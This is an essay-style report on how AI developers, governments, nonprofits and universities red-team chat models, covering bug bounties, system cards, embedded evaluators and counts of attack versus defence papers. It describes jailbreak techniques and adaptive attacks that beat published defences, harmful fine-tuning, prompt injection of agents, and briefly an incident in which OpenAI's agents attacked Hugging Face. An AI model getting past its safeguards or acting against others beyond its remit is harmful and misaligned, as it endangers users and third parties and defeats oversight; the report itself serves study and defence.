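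The rules have changed little. For its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI invited people from a list of trusted red-teamers and considered new applicants, who had to describe their experience and their plan. To win the full reward, someone had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, starting from a new chat. For GPT-5, the prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation system. In both 2025 programmes, the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts could win $10,000.

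OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) doesn't include that second prize, although the company could still make smaller awards. A real attacker doesn't need a single prompt that works for everything, so an unclaimed top prize wouldn't prove that the safeguards had worked.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward. It gave no reason for the increase. Universal jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or the company may consider them more dangerous as its models become more capable in biology. OpenAI also didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier rewards.

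Participants in every programme have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three, it covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI can publish results, but a participant who discovers a new kind of attack needs the company's permission to write a paper about it. This makes the programmes less attractive to academics, and the work of any who do take part may not appear in a count of papers.

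### Jailbreaks and ordinary software bugs

Most companies' bug bounties are for software flaws, such as an error that lets someone read another customer's data. These flaws are easier to judge than jailbreaks because they either give the attacker access or they don't. Developers can also often fix them by correcting the faulty code. A jailbreak exploits what a model has learned, so blocking one prompt may leave many similar ones that still work.

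OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty covers conventional software flaws. In March 2026, the company added a separate public Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and AI-specific risks (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that the new programme is run on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform. It covers attacks in which text, on a web page for example, takes control of a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time.

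OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, which the company leaves to the private programmes. It rules out rewards for getting a model to be rude or to give information that is easy to find with a search engine. By that standard, many successful attacks on academic benchmarks such as AdvBench wouldn't earn a reward.

News reports about AI companies' bounties or security often concern ordinary software security. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, from September 2026, describes a break-in at OpenAI by Hacktron, a small Indian firm. Hale's (2026) *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reports that OpenAI raised its rewards for security researchers in November. Neither article is evidence about how easily people can jailbreak OpenAI's models.

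### What do system cards disclose?

Developers publish most of their results on a particular model in its system card. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Fable 5 is a publicly available model of the same class as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards.

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* summarises the card's results on attempts to misuse Fable 5 for hacking:

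- In a public bug bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked on particular, simpler tasks.
- A private bounty brought in 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks.
- The security firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with an older model behind Fable's safeguards and failed.
- An outside partner, which the card doesn't name, found that the final version never complied with a single-message request for help with a cyberattack.

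This is far more than an assurance that the company tested its model. But readers can't check the work of an unnamed tester, and 20 hours is short compared with the 27 hours that testers needed, on average, to find each universal jailbreak in Anthropic's older classifiers.

Shortly after Fable 5's release, someone claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, because only the developer has the unprotected model needed for comparison.

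System cards include some unfavorable results. In a later card, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones.

Developers differ in what they disclose. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI reviewed what companies had published about their models up to early 2025. They argued that readers need test results from both before and after a company adds its safeguards. The earlier results show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the later ones show how well the safeguards work.

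Researchers found that companies rarely published test results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Google reported only on the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, and Anthropic only on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests. Meta published one sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1 for weapons risks, stating that it hadn't detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. DeepSeek's documentation for V3 included no safety evaluation.

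Anthropic has since begun to report both what its models can do without safeguards and attempts to break the safeguards. In the June 2026 card, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it reported internal and external attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards against use for hacking.

### Is the secrecy justified?

Companies have a good reason not to publish jailbreaks that work. Anyone can copy a published prompt immediately, while the developer may need time to fix the weakness, and the same prompt might work on other companies' models. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known technique could speed up misuse. The risk is most serious with weapons. Delaney and colleagues noted that it applies to revealing defences as well as attacks.

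The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason to withhold basic facts about a test, such as how many people took part, how long they spent, what counted as success and whether anyone won. Anthropic published all of these for its prototype test and its public challenge. It also named the winners of the challenge and described their methods in general terms. OpenAI could probably publish the same facts about its biology bounties without helping attackers.

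Secrecy also hinders defenders, because other developers can't protect their models against an attack they haven't heard of, and academics can't study why it works. Outsiders have to trust the company's grading too. In the February 2025 challenge, for example, Anthropic alone decided that only one of the four winning entries was truly universal. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater".

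One compromise is to delay publication until a stronger defence is ready. Anthropic described the two kinds of attack that beat its old classifiers once it had a stronger system, and other researchers can now test their own defences against the same ideas. Some risk remains because other products may still have the weakness.

Bowen and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which companies would have to give detailed results to approved government bodies and publish a minimum amount for everyone else. Officials could then check a company's claims without making its jailbreaks public. Academics still couldn't build on the findings, so they would gain more from delayed publication.

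## Who else tests these models, and who sets the terms?

Government institutes, nonprofits, start-ups and industry consortia also test chat models, sometimes with money or help from the companies whose models they test. Developers now let a few outsiders see much more than ordinary customers can, on terms that the developers largely set. Dividing the field into universities and companies obscures these connections and differences in access.

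### Governments and nonprofits

The UK AI Security Institute has its own red team, which attacks models' safeguards and works with developers to improve them. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tried. Some newer models took much longer to break. For two models released six months apart, the time needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours, which is still feasible for a determined attacker.

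The institute also studies fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the public interface, without seeing its parameters, and a customer can use this access to weaken the model's refusals. In December 2023, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported that fine-tuning GPT-4 on 15 harmful examples could remove its core safeguards. Two years later, UK AISI presented a paper at NeurIPS on the limits of current defences against such attacks.

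Another of the institute's NeurIPS papers, written with the nonprofit EleutherAI, tested a different defence, removing harmful material from the data before training a model. This can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as safeguards added after training. Only those who train a model from the start can filter its data, so outsiders can develop the method but can't apply it to Claude or ChatGPT.

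FAR.AI also compares developers by running the same tests on their models, as it did with four leading models in July 2026. Its testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. They didn't get past those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though other attackers might. Readers can't make this kind of comparison from system cards, because each developer chooses its own tests.

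Two months earlier, FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and its attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area tried, including weapons and hacking. One attack was a jailbreak already published for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked without any changes. Outside testers can therefore use old attacks to check whether a developer has fixed known weaknesses.

Classifying research by employer can hide a nonprofit's ties to industry and government. The nonprofit FAR.AI secured over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025 from funders including several philanthropies and the AI Safety Fund, which the large developers support through the Frontier Model Forum. In 2026, the European Commission's AI Office chose FAR.AI to lead research on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

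### Competitions and consortia

Carnegie Mellon researchers who had worked on the 2023 suffix attack founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI security testing. One of them, Zico Kolter, is a professor at the university and joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A count of papers by employer would list his under the university or the start-up and would not show his link to OpenAI.

In 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI ran what the institute called the largest public red-teaming competition so far. Participants attacked AI agents, which can take actions for a user, such as sending messages or changing files. Across more than 40 realistic scenarios, 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 30.

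The participants could learn from their failures and concentrate on whatever seemed weakest, so this rate isn't the chance that a typical attack works. The low rate also isn't very reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying, and an agent that breaks a rule may do damage immediately, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer does damage only if someone acts on it.

Public events of this kind go back at least to August 2023, when more than 2,000 people tried to break chat models from several companies at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Like a developer's bounty, a competition can attract people who would never write a paper, but it can also cover several companies' models at once rather than only one developer's.

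The consortium MLCommons goes further in mixing sectors. The authors of its October 2026 jailbreak benchmark include people from Microsoft, Qualcomm, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, as well as those from Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Maple and colleagues, who sent 264 harmful requests to each model both plainly and as jailbreaks, measured the damage with what they call the Resilience Gap:

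Resilience Gap = % of safe answers to plain requests − % of safe answers under attack

The average gap was 7.57 percentage points, but it was about 21 points for the three smallest of the eight models, which had up to 31 billion parameters. If all eight models count equally, the average for the five larger ones must have been about zero. Three of them gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one.

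The larger models may really be more robust. They may also have misinterpreted the disguised requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, harmful or not. The study's automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The researchers tested only eight models, so they treat the difference between large and small ones as tentative.

MLCommons keeps its attack prompts and code private, partly so that developers can't train their models to pass the test. It lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence, and it consulted industry partners before deciding what to publish. An academic therefore needs MLCommons' permission to check the results fully, even though the models are available to everyone. University benchmarks such as HarmBench are easier to check, but also easier to train against.

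### What can researchers do with an ordinary account?

Anyone can open an account and test a closed model without telling the developer, choose their own questions, and publish the answers without showing anyone a draft. But developers' terms of service generally forbid bypassing safeguards, which jailbreak researchers have to do. A developer's monitoring system may not distinguish a researcher from a criminal, and the company can suspend the account in the middle of a study.

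In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported that some researchers feared suspension or legal action. They proposed that developers promise not to sue people doing safety research in good faith or suspend their accounts. They considered companies' existing researcher programmes a poor substitute. A company that decides who gets access can favour people it expects to be friendly, and even fair selection leaves out most of the people who might find a problem.

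Developers can't easily tell who is acting in good faith. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher, so a developer can't exempt everyone who says they are one. It could ask universities or another independent body to vet people, but this would exclude many skilled amateurs.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, returned to the problem and proposed standard forms for reporting flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to send one report to every company it might affect. The last proposal matters for jailbreaks because an attack on one company's model may also work on another's. At present, a bounty hunter who reports a jailbreak to one developer under a confidentiality agreement may not be able to warn the others.

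Developers have introduced parts of this through their bounties, but not an open channel for reporting jailbreaks. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and its private programmes accept only approved people.

Some evaluators have adopted their own disclosure rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and requires evaluators to have a public policy on disclosing flaws. The nonprofit research lab Transluce wrote its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to meet this requirement. The policy treats universal jailbreaks like security holes in software, so Transluce normally tells the developer about them before it tells the public. Most other problems with a model's behaviour fall into a separate category.

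This seems a sensible distinction. An attacker could use a universal jailbreak the day it is published, but would gain very little from learning that a chatbot flatters its users. Still, these rules only describe what the evaluator will do for the developer, whereas a safe harbour would be a promise from the developer to the evaluator.

### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, explains why this can be too late in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a misbehaving model could do serious harm in that time. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can assess by talking to the model. Apollo Research gives the example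 of an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the notes they write while working out an answer. But METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review, but did neither.

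In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff had started work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

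Сизов (2026) quotes the main terms in the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks.

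OpenAI first published the areas it wanted assessors to examine and the principles they should follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

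Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their developer's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. All three projects concern what a model does when nobody is trying to break it, so none is mainly about jailbreaks, but they show what developers ask for in return for deep access.

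| | Ordinary account | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides who takes part | Anyone can sign up | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Size or length | No fixed limit | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What they can examine | The product's answers | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff can | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, their chains of thought and selected internal tests |
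| What the company can keep out of the report | Nothing, because it doesn't review the work | Information in set categories, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| Can they tell readers that cuts affected the work? | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, and it can't publish any results about that model. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

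Apollo Research also can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

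Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told a reporter that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

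### Does closer access make outsiders dependent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the bluntest case against the Anthropic arrangement. It was written after Amodei's promise but before the company published its terms. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties couldn't legally audit a company. METR is also small, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

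The last objection is probably the most serious. A bank can't turn its examiners away, because the law gives them the right to be there. An evaluator who has only the company's permission may hesitate to publish something that could end its access. Even an honest evaluator choosing between two questions, for instance, might pick the one less likely to embarrass the company. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, which removes one reason to please the company. But it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, and the two organizations haven't settled the details.

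Goodfire's role is less like an audit. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may still be valuable, but it shouldn't count as a check on OpenAI.

However, evaluators have already published findings that they couldn't have reached with an ordinary account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to NPR, its conclusions led some people in the field to call for new regulation, which suggests that METR wasn't just serving the company's interests.

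But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the same assessment, a much broader right than the set categories in its October announcement allow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The narrower terms may not have applied to this assessment, or the categories may be wider in practice than they sound. Either way, readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see.

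This is better than trusting the company alone. Apollo Research rightly considers it essential to be allowed to explain the limits of its work. A report that lists what the assessors couldn't check is much more useful than one that leaves this out. But other researchers can't repeat an assessment that depends on confidential records, so they can't independently find honest mistakes in it.

Someone testing a model through an ordinary account can criticise the developer freely, and anyone else can try the same prompts. But the tester can't find out why an attack failed or whether the company already knew about it. This freedom is very useful for jailbreak research because most attackers also use the public interface. It is much less useful for questions about training or a company's internal use of its models, which outsiders with ordinary accounts can't study directly.

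Developers could offer both kinds of access. METR now works inside two competing companies, so it may notice that one has solved a problem the other is still working on, although confidentiality may limit what it can share. A safe harbour would protect the many researchers whom no company invites. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public scrutiny, and it plans to continue its fully public research.

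So far, neither company has named a university among its embedded evaluators. University groups have the skills for some of this work, but a doctoral student would take a risk by spending months on a project whose evidence a company can remove.

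## Do universities attack while companies defend?

Universities and companies both publish papers on attacks and defences. The common picture of academics breaking chat models and companies protecting them is much more accurate for the defences inside closed products such as ChatGPT and Claude, because only the developer can install them.

### Counting attacks and defences

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 16 systematisation-of-knowledge papers, long reviews in which security researchers organise the work on one topic. Zhang labelled each cited paper by hand, usually from its title and the review's description, and checked the abstract when those weren't enough. An attack paper mainly finds, demonstrates, improves or evaluates a way to exploit a weakness. A defence paper mainly prevents, detects or limits such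 attacks, or proves that a system can withstand them. The analysis leaves out surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers that weren't mainly about either attack or defence.

After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defence.

This ratio depends heavily on which topics the reviews cover. One review, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defences. Another, on mathematical guarantees of robustness, cites 162 defences and 19 attacks. The table shows the ratio without each of them. Its totals are higher than Zhang's because a paper counts once for every review that cites it.

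| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of robustness guarantees | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |

Attacks still outnumber defences in every row, and 12 of the 16 reviews in Zhang's table (11 according to the text) cite more attacks than defences. So these reviews probably lean towards attacks, but the size of the lean is uncertain.

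Attack papers outnumber defence papers by a much wider margin in security venues (189 to 90) than in AI venues (332 to 297). The gap in AI venues seems to come from computer vision, where CVPR, a leading conference, had more than four attack papers per defence paper. The large general AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, each had slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Academics publish in both kinds of venue, so whether a researcher works on attacks or defences may depend more on what reviewers in that community reward than on the researcher's employer.

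### Why surveys are a biased sample

Zhang also counted the attack and defence papers in a further set of surveys, including four about language models.

| Survey of language models | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attacks and defences, 2024 | 53 | 30 | 1.77 |
| Safeguards, 2025 | 37 | 17 | 2.18 |
| Jailbreaks of leading chatbots, 2026 | 25 | 31 | 0.81 |
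| Jailbreak attacks, defences and evaluation, 2026 | 41 | 8 | 5.13 |

The two surveys from 2026 both aim to cover jailbreak attacks and defences, but one has six times as many attacks per defence as the other. The research itself can't have differed that much, so most of the gap must come from how work was selected for each survey.

Reviews tend to cite well-known papers, and a surprising attack may get more attention than a modest improvement in a defence. The mix of citations also depends on the review's topic. A review of one kind of attack will cite a lot of attacks, while a review of jailbreak guardrails, one of Zhang's 16, cites 58 defences and 35 attacks. Reviews also take a long time to write and publish, so they miss recent work. Zhang warns that this lag probably explains why the gap between attacks and defences appears to narrow after 2022, when research on chat models took off.

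Zhang reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence across the 15 surveys for which the study gives a ratio. But averaging ratios exaggerates the lean towards attacks, because a survey with twice as many attacks as defences and another with half as many would average 1.25 instead of 1. Adding up the papers in those 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 attacks per defence.

A count that doesn't rely on citations gives no clearer answer. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how far AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 422 were mainly about red-teaming, 127 about adversarial robustness and 124 about safeguards. If all the robustness and safeguard papers count as defence, red-teaming papers outnumber defence papers by 1.68 to 1. But another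 398 papers were about alignment training, which includes teaching models to refuse. If those count as defence too, defence papers outnumber red-teaming papers by 649 to 422.

Research on at least one neighbouring topic covers attacks and defences about equally. For robots and other physical systems run by large AI models, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists 58 attacks and 61 defences.

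None of these counts includes where the authors worked, but Zhang's can be combined with the earlier estimate that universities and nonprofits lead between two-thirds and four-fifths of jailbreak papers. About 45% of Zhang's papers are defences. If companies lead only a fifth of jailbreak papers, they can't lead most of the defences, even if all their papers are defences. If they lead a third, more than two-thirds of their papers would have to be defences for them to lead most of that work. This is rough, because the figures come from different collections, but it suggests that universities and nonprofits probably lead most of the attack papers and most of the defence papers.

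### Why are attacks easier to publish?

The most convincing of Zhang's explanations is that attacks and defences have to prove different things. Suppose D is a chat model with a defence and G is a harmful goal. An attack paper has to show that

JUDGE(D(P), G) = True for at least one input P

while a perfect defence would require

JUDGE(D(P), G) = False for every input P

and the same for every other harmful goal. One example proves the first claim, but no number of failed attacks proves the second. The defence also has to leave the model useful.

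New models make attacks even easier to publish, because researchers can try a known method on each one. In *do not write jailbreak papers*, a 2025 post on the ICLR conference blog, Javier Rando complained that many academics were doing little more than raising the success rate of attacks on well-known weaknesses by a few percentage points. Some of his colleagues replied that even small advances bring people into the field and build shared knowledge. They may be right, but the number of attack papers can still be much larger than the number of new ideas in them.

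Defence can also require changes to a production system. Zhang's main example is the theft of a neural network by measuring physical signals from the chip that runs it. A laboratory can steal a network this way with ordinary equipment, but preventing the theft may require redesigned hardware. This reasoning applies only partly to jailbreaks, because a university can invent a defence and test it on an open-weight model. It can't test the defence on a company's real traffic, which Anthropic used for its Constitutional Classifiers.

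The third explanation is that companies keep many of their defences to themselves. Zhang cites a review of model theft that reports no known industry defences against several of the threats, and Zhang points out that such defences may exist unpublished. Outside attackers have the opposite incentive, since they often do the work in order to publish it.

AI companies' disclosures support this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies out of five on what they disclosed about the safeguards built into their main models. Anthropic and OpenAI got four each, Google two and Meta none. No company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of these safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reached a similar result for the companies' written safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored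 highest for their planned safeguards against misuse, but got only 40% each, partly because the plans were vague.

If companies publish few of their defences, attacks will make up a larger share of the literature than of all the work done. But companies also keep most of their red-teaming private, so nobody knows whether counting the unpublished work would raise or lower that share.

Zhang considers the objection that a young field ought to study attacks first, because nobody can defend against a threat they don't understand. The objection is reasonable for new products such as web-browsing agents, but less convincing for older topics such as adversarial images, where researchers have spent years finding and classifying attacks. Zhang also notes that across the 16 reviews, the gap between attacks and defences widened as the field grew. If researchers studied attacks more only because the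 field was young, the gap should have narrowed.

### University defences and company attacks

Some of the best-known jailbreak papers don't fit the pattern of universities attacking and companies defending. In October 2023, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), all at the University of Pennsylvania, published *SmoothLLM*, which they called the first algorithm designed to prevent jailbreaks. Their defence relies on the fact that computer-generated attack strings often stop working if a few characters change. It makes several copies of the user's prompt, randomly alters characters in each one, and combines the model's responses to decide how to answer. It works with any language model and doesn't need access to its parameters, so academics could develop it without a developer's help.

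The same four people, with two co-authors, also wrote PAIR, the automated attack that the Penn group published that month. The group therefore worked on both attacks and defenses.

Circuit breakers are another defence with academic roots. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models to disrupt the internal activity behind a harmful answer as they produce it. Unlike refusal training, this defence acts on the harmful content whatever the prompt looks like.

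Nine of the paper's ten authors listed the start-up Gray Swan as an affiliation, three listed Carnegie Mellon, and three listed the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Several listed more than one. If each author's credit is split equally among their affiliations, Gray Swan gets about 68% of the paper, the Center for AI Safety 18% and Carnegie Mellon 13%. By that count the defence is mostly company work, although Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon.

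Companies have published attacks too. Anthropic published one called many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), all at Microsoft, introduced another, called Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They reported high success rates on models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Microsoft was therefore testing other companies' models from outside, much as a university would.

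These examples show that the division isn't strict, but not how common the exceptions are. Company papers could still be more likely than university papers to be about defences. To find out, someone would need to label a large sample of papers by employer and by whether they are about attacks or defences.

### When the developers attacked the defences

In October 2025, researchers from three rival developers published an attack paper together. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). These were the authors' employers:

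| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1 |
| HackAPrompt, which runs red-teaming competitions | 2, one of them also at MATS |
| AI Sequrity Company | 1 |
| ETH Zurich | 1 |
| Northeastern University | 1 |

On a fractional count, frontier developers get nine-fourteenths of the credit for the paper and universities get two-fourteenths. Some of the targets were commercial products, including a detector from the security firm Protect AI and Google's own Model Armor. This is almost the reverse of the common picture, in which universities attack and companies defend.

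The researchers used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the attempt based on how the defence responds. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The rate for one defence rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96%, and the attacks on another defence, circuit breakers, succeeded every time.

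The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On some of the defences and scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. This is more evidence that people are still better than automated methods at finding some weaknesses.

The original defenders needn't have been dishonest, since many had tested their defence on a fixed list of old attacks or with a general attack program that nobody had adapted to the defence. Designers also tend to think of the attacks their defence was built to stop, while an outsider who wants to break it has a better reason to look for others. Outsiders had raised doubts about circuit breakers more than a year earlier. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to one of the attacks in the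 original evaluation. That attack directly altered the numbers a model receives as input, which ordinary users can't do, so Schwinn was careful about applying the result to real products.

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works when only the defence's own authors have measured it. This applies to companies as much as to universities, and perhaps more, because outsiders can rarely inspect a company's defence in detail. By May 2026, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a re-examination of a jailbreak defence, described adaptive testing as a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

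The 12 results don't mean every defence is useless. The researchers chose which defences to test, and only two of those defences were mainly for jailbreaks. The attackers had a lot of computing power and sometimes saw a detector's confidence score, which a company could hide from its users. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

At least one other defence has done better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small independent test of a system that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attackers adapted and 2.6% afterwards. This approach can stop an agent from sending a file, but it would do little against a jailbreak, where the harm is in the text of the answer.

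### Who controls the defences in products?

Companies control the defences that protect users of closed models. A university can publish a filter or a training method, but only OpenAI can add it to ChatGPT.

Developers also combine several safeguards because each has limitations, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Academic papers often test one defence at a time, which could make a whole product look weaker than it is. But Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters, so adding more filters isn't a complete solution.

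The claim that companies defend is therefore true of closed products, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, and wide differences in what developers share about them. The claim is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who runs a copy can add a defence, including one from a university.

Universities attack commercial language models, and so do the companies that develop them. The academic attacks are easier to see because more of them are published as papers.

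Universities may contribute more to defence than is visible. A developer can use an idea from a university's paper in a closed product without telling anyone, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's protection began as academic research.

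## Does the same division of work hold for the rest of alignment research?

Universities and nonprofits lead most of the published work on jailbreaks. Their lead may not extend to the rest of alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, because some of it is harder to do from outside AI companies. Most research on the inner workings of open-weight models is as easy to do from outside as jailbreak research, but studying how training changes the goals of the strongest models is much harder without a developer's help.

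### What made jailbreaks easy to study from outside?

Outside researchers had four advantages when they studied jailbreaks:

- The target was public. Anyone could open an account and send requests to ChatGPT or Claude.
- A trial was cheap. PAIR, the attack from the University of Pennsylvania, cost about three cents per jailbreak on Vicuna.
- Success was visible in the output. Researchers disagreed about borderline cases, but they only had to read the model's answer.
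- Open models could stand in for closed ones. Attack suffixes that Zou's group found on Vicuna and Guanaco often worked on GPT-3.5 too.

None of these conditions held perfectly for jailbreak research. For example, the same suffixes almost never worked on Claude 2. Other alignment questions meet the conditions to very different degrees.

| Question | Is the target public? | Is a trial cheap? | Is success visible in the output? | Can open models stand in for closed ones? |
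|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do people get past a model's refusals? | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Often |
| What do the parts inside a model do? | Only in open-weight models | Usually | No, but researchers can switch parts off and see what changes | Probably, but outsiders can't check |
| How does training change a model's goals? | Rarely, because few developers release versions from during training | Only with small models | Often not | Unclear, and one attempt to repeat a result on an open model failed |
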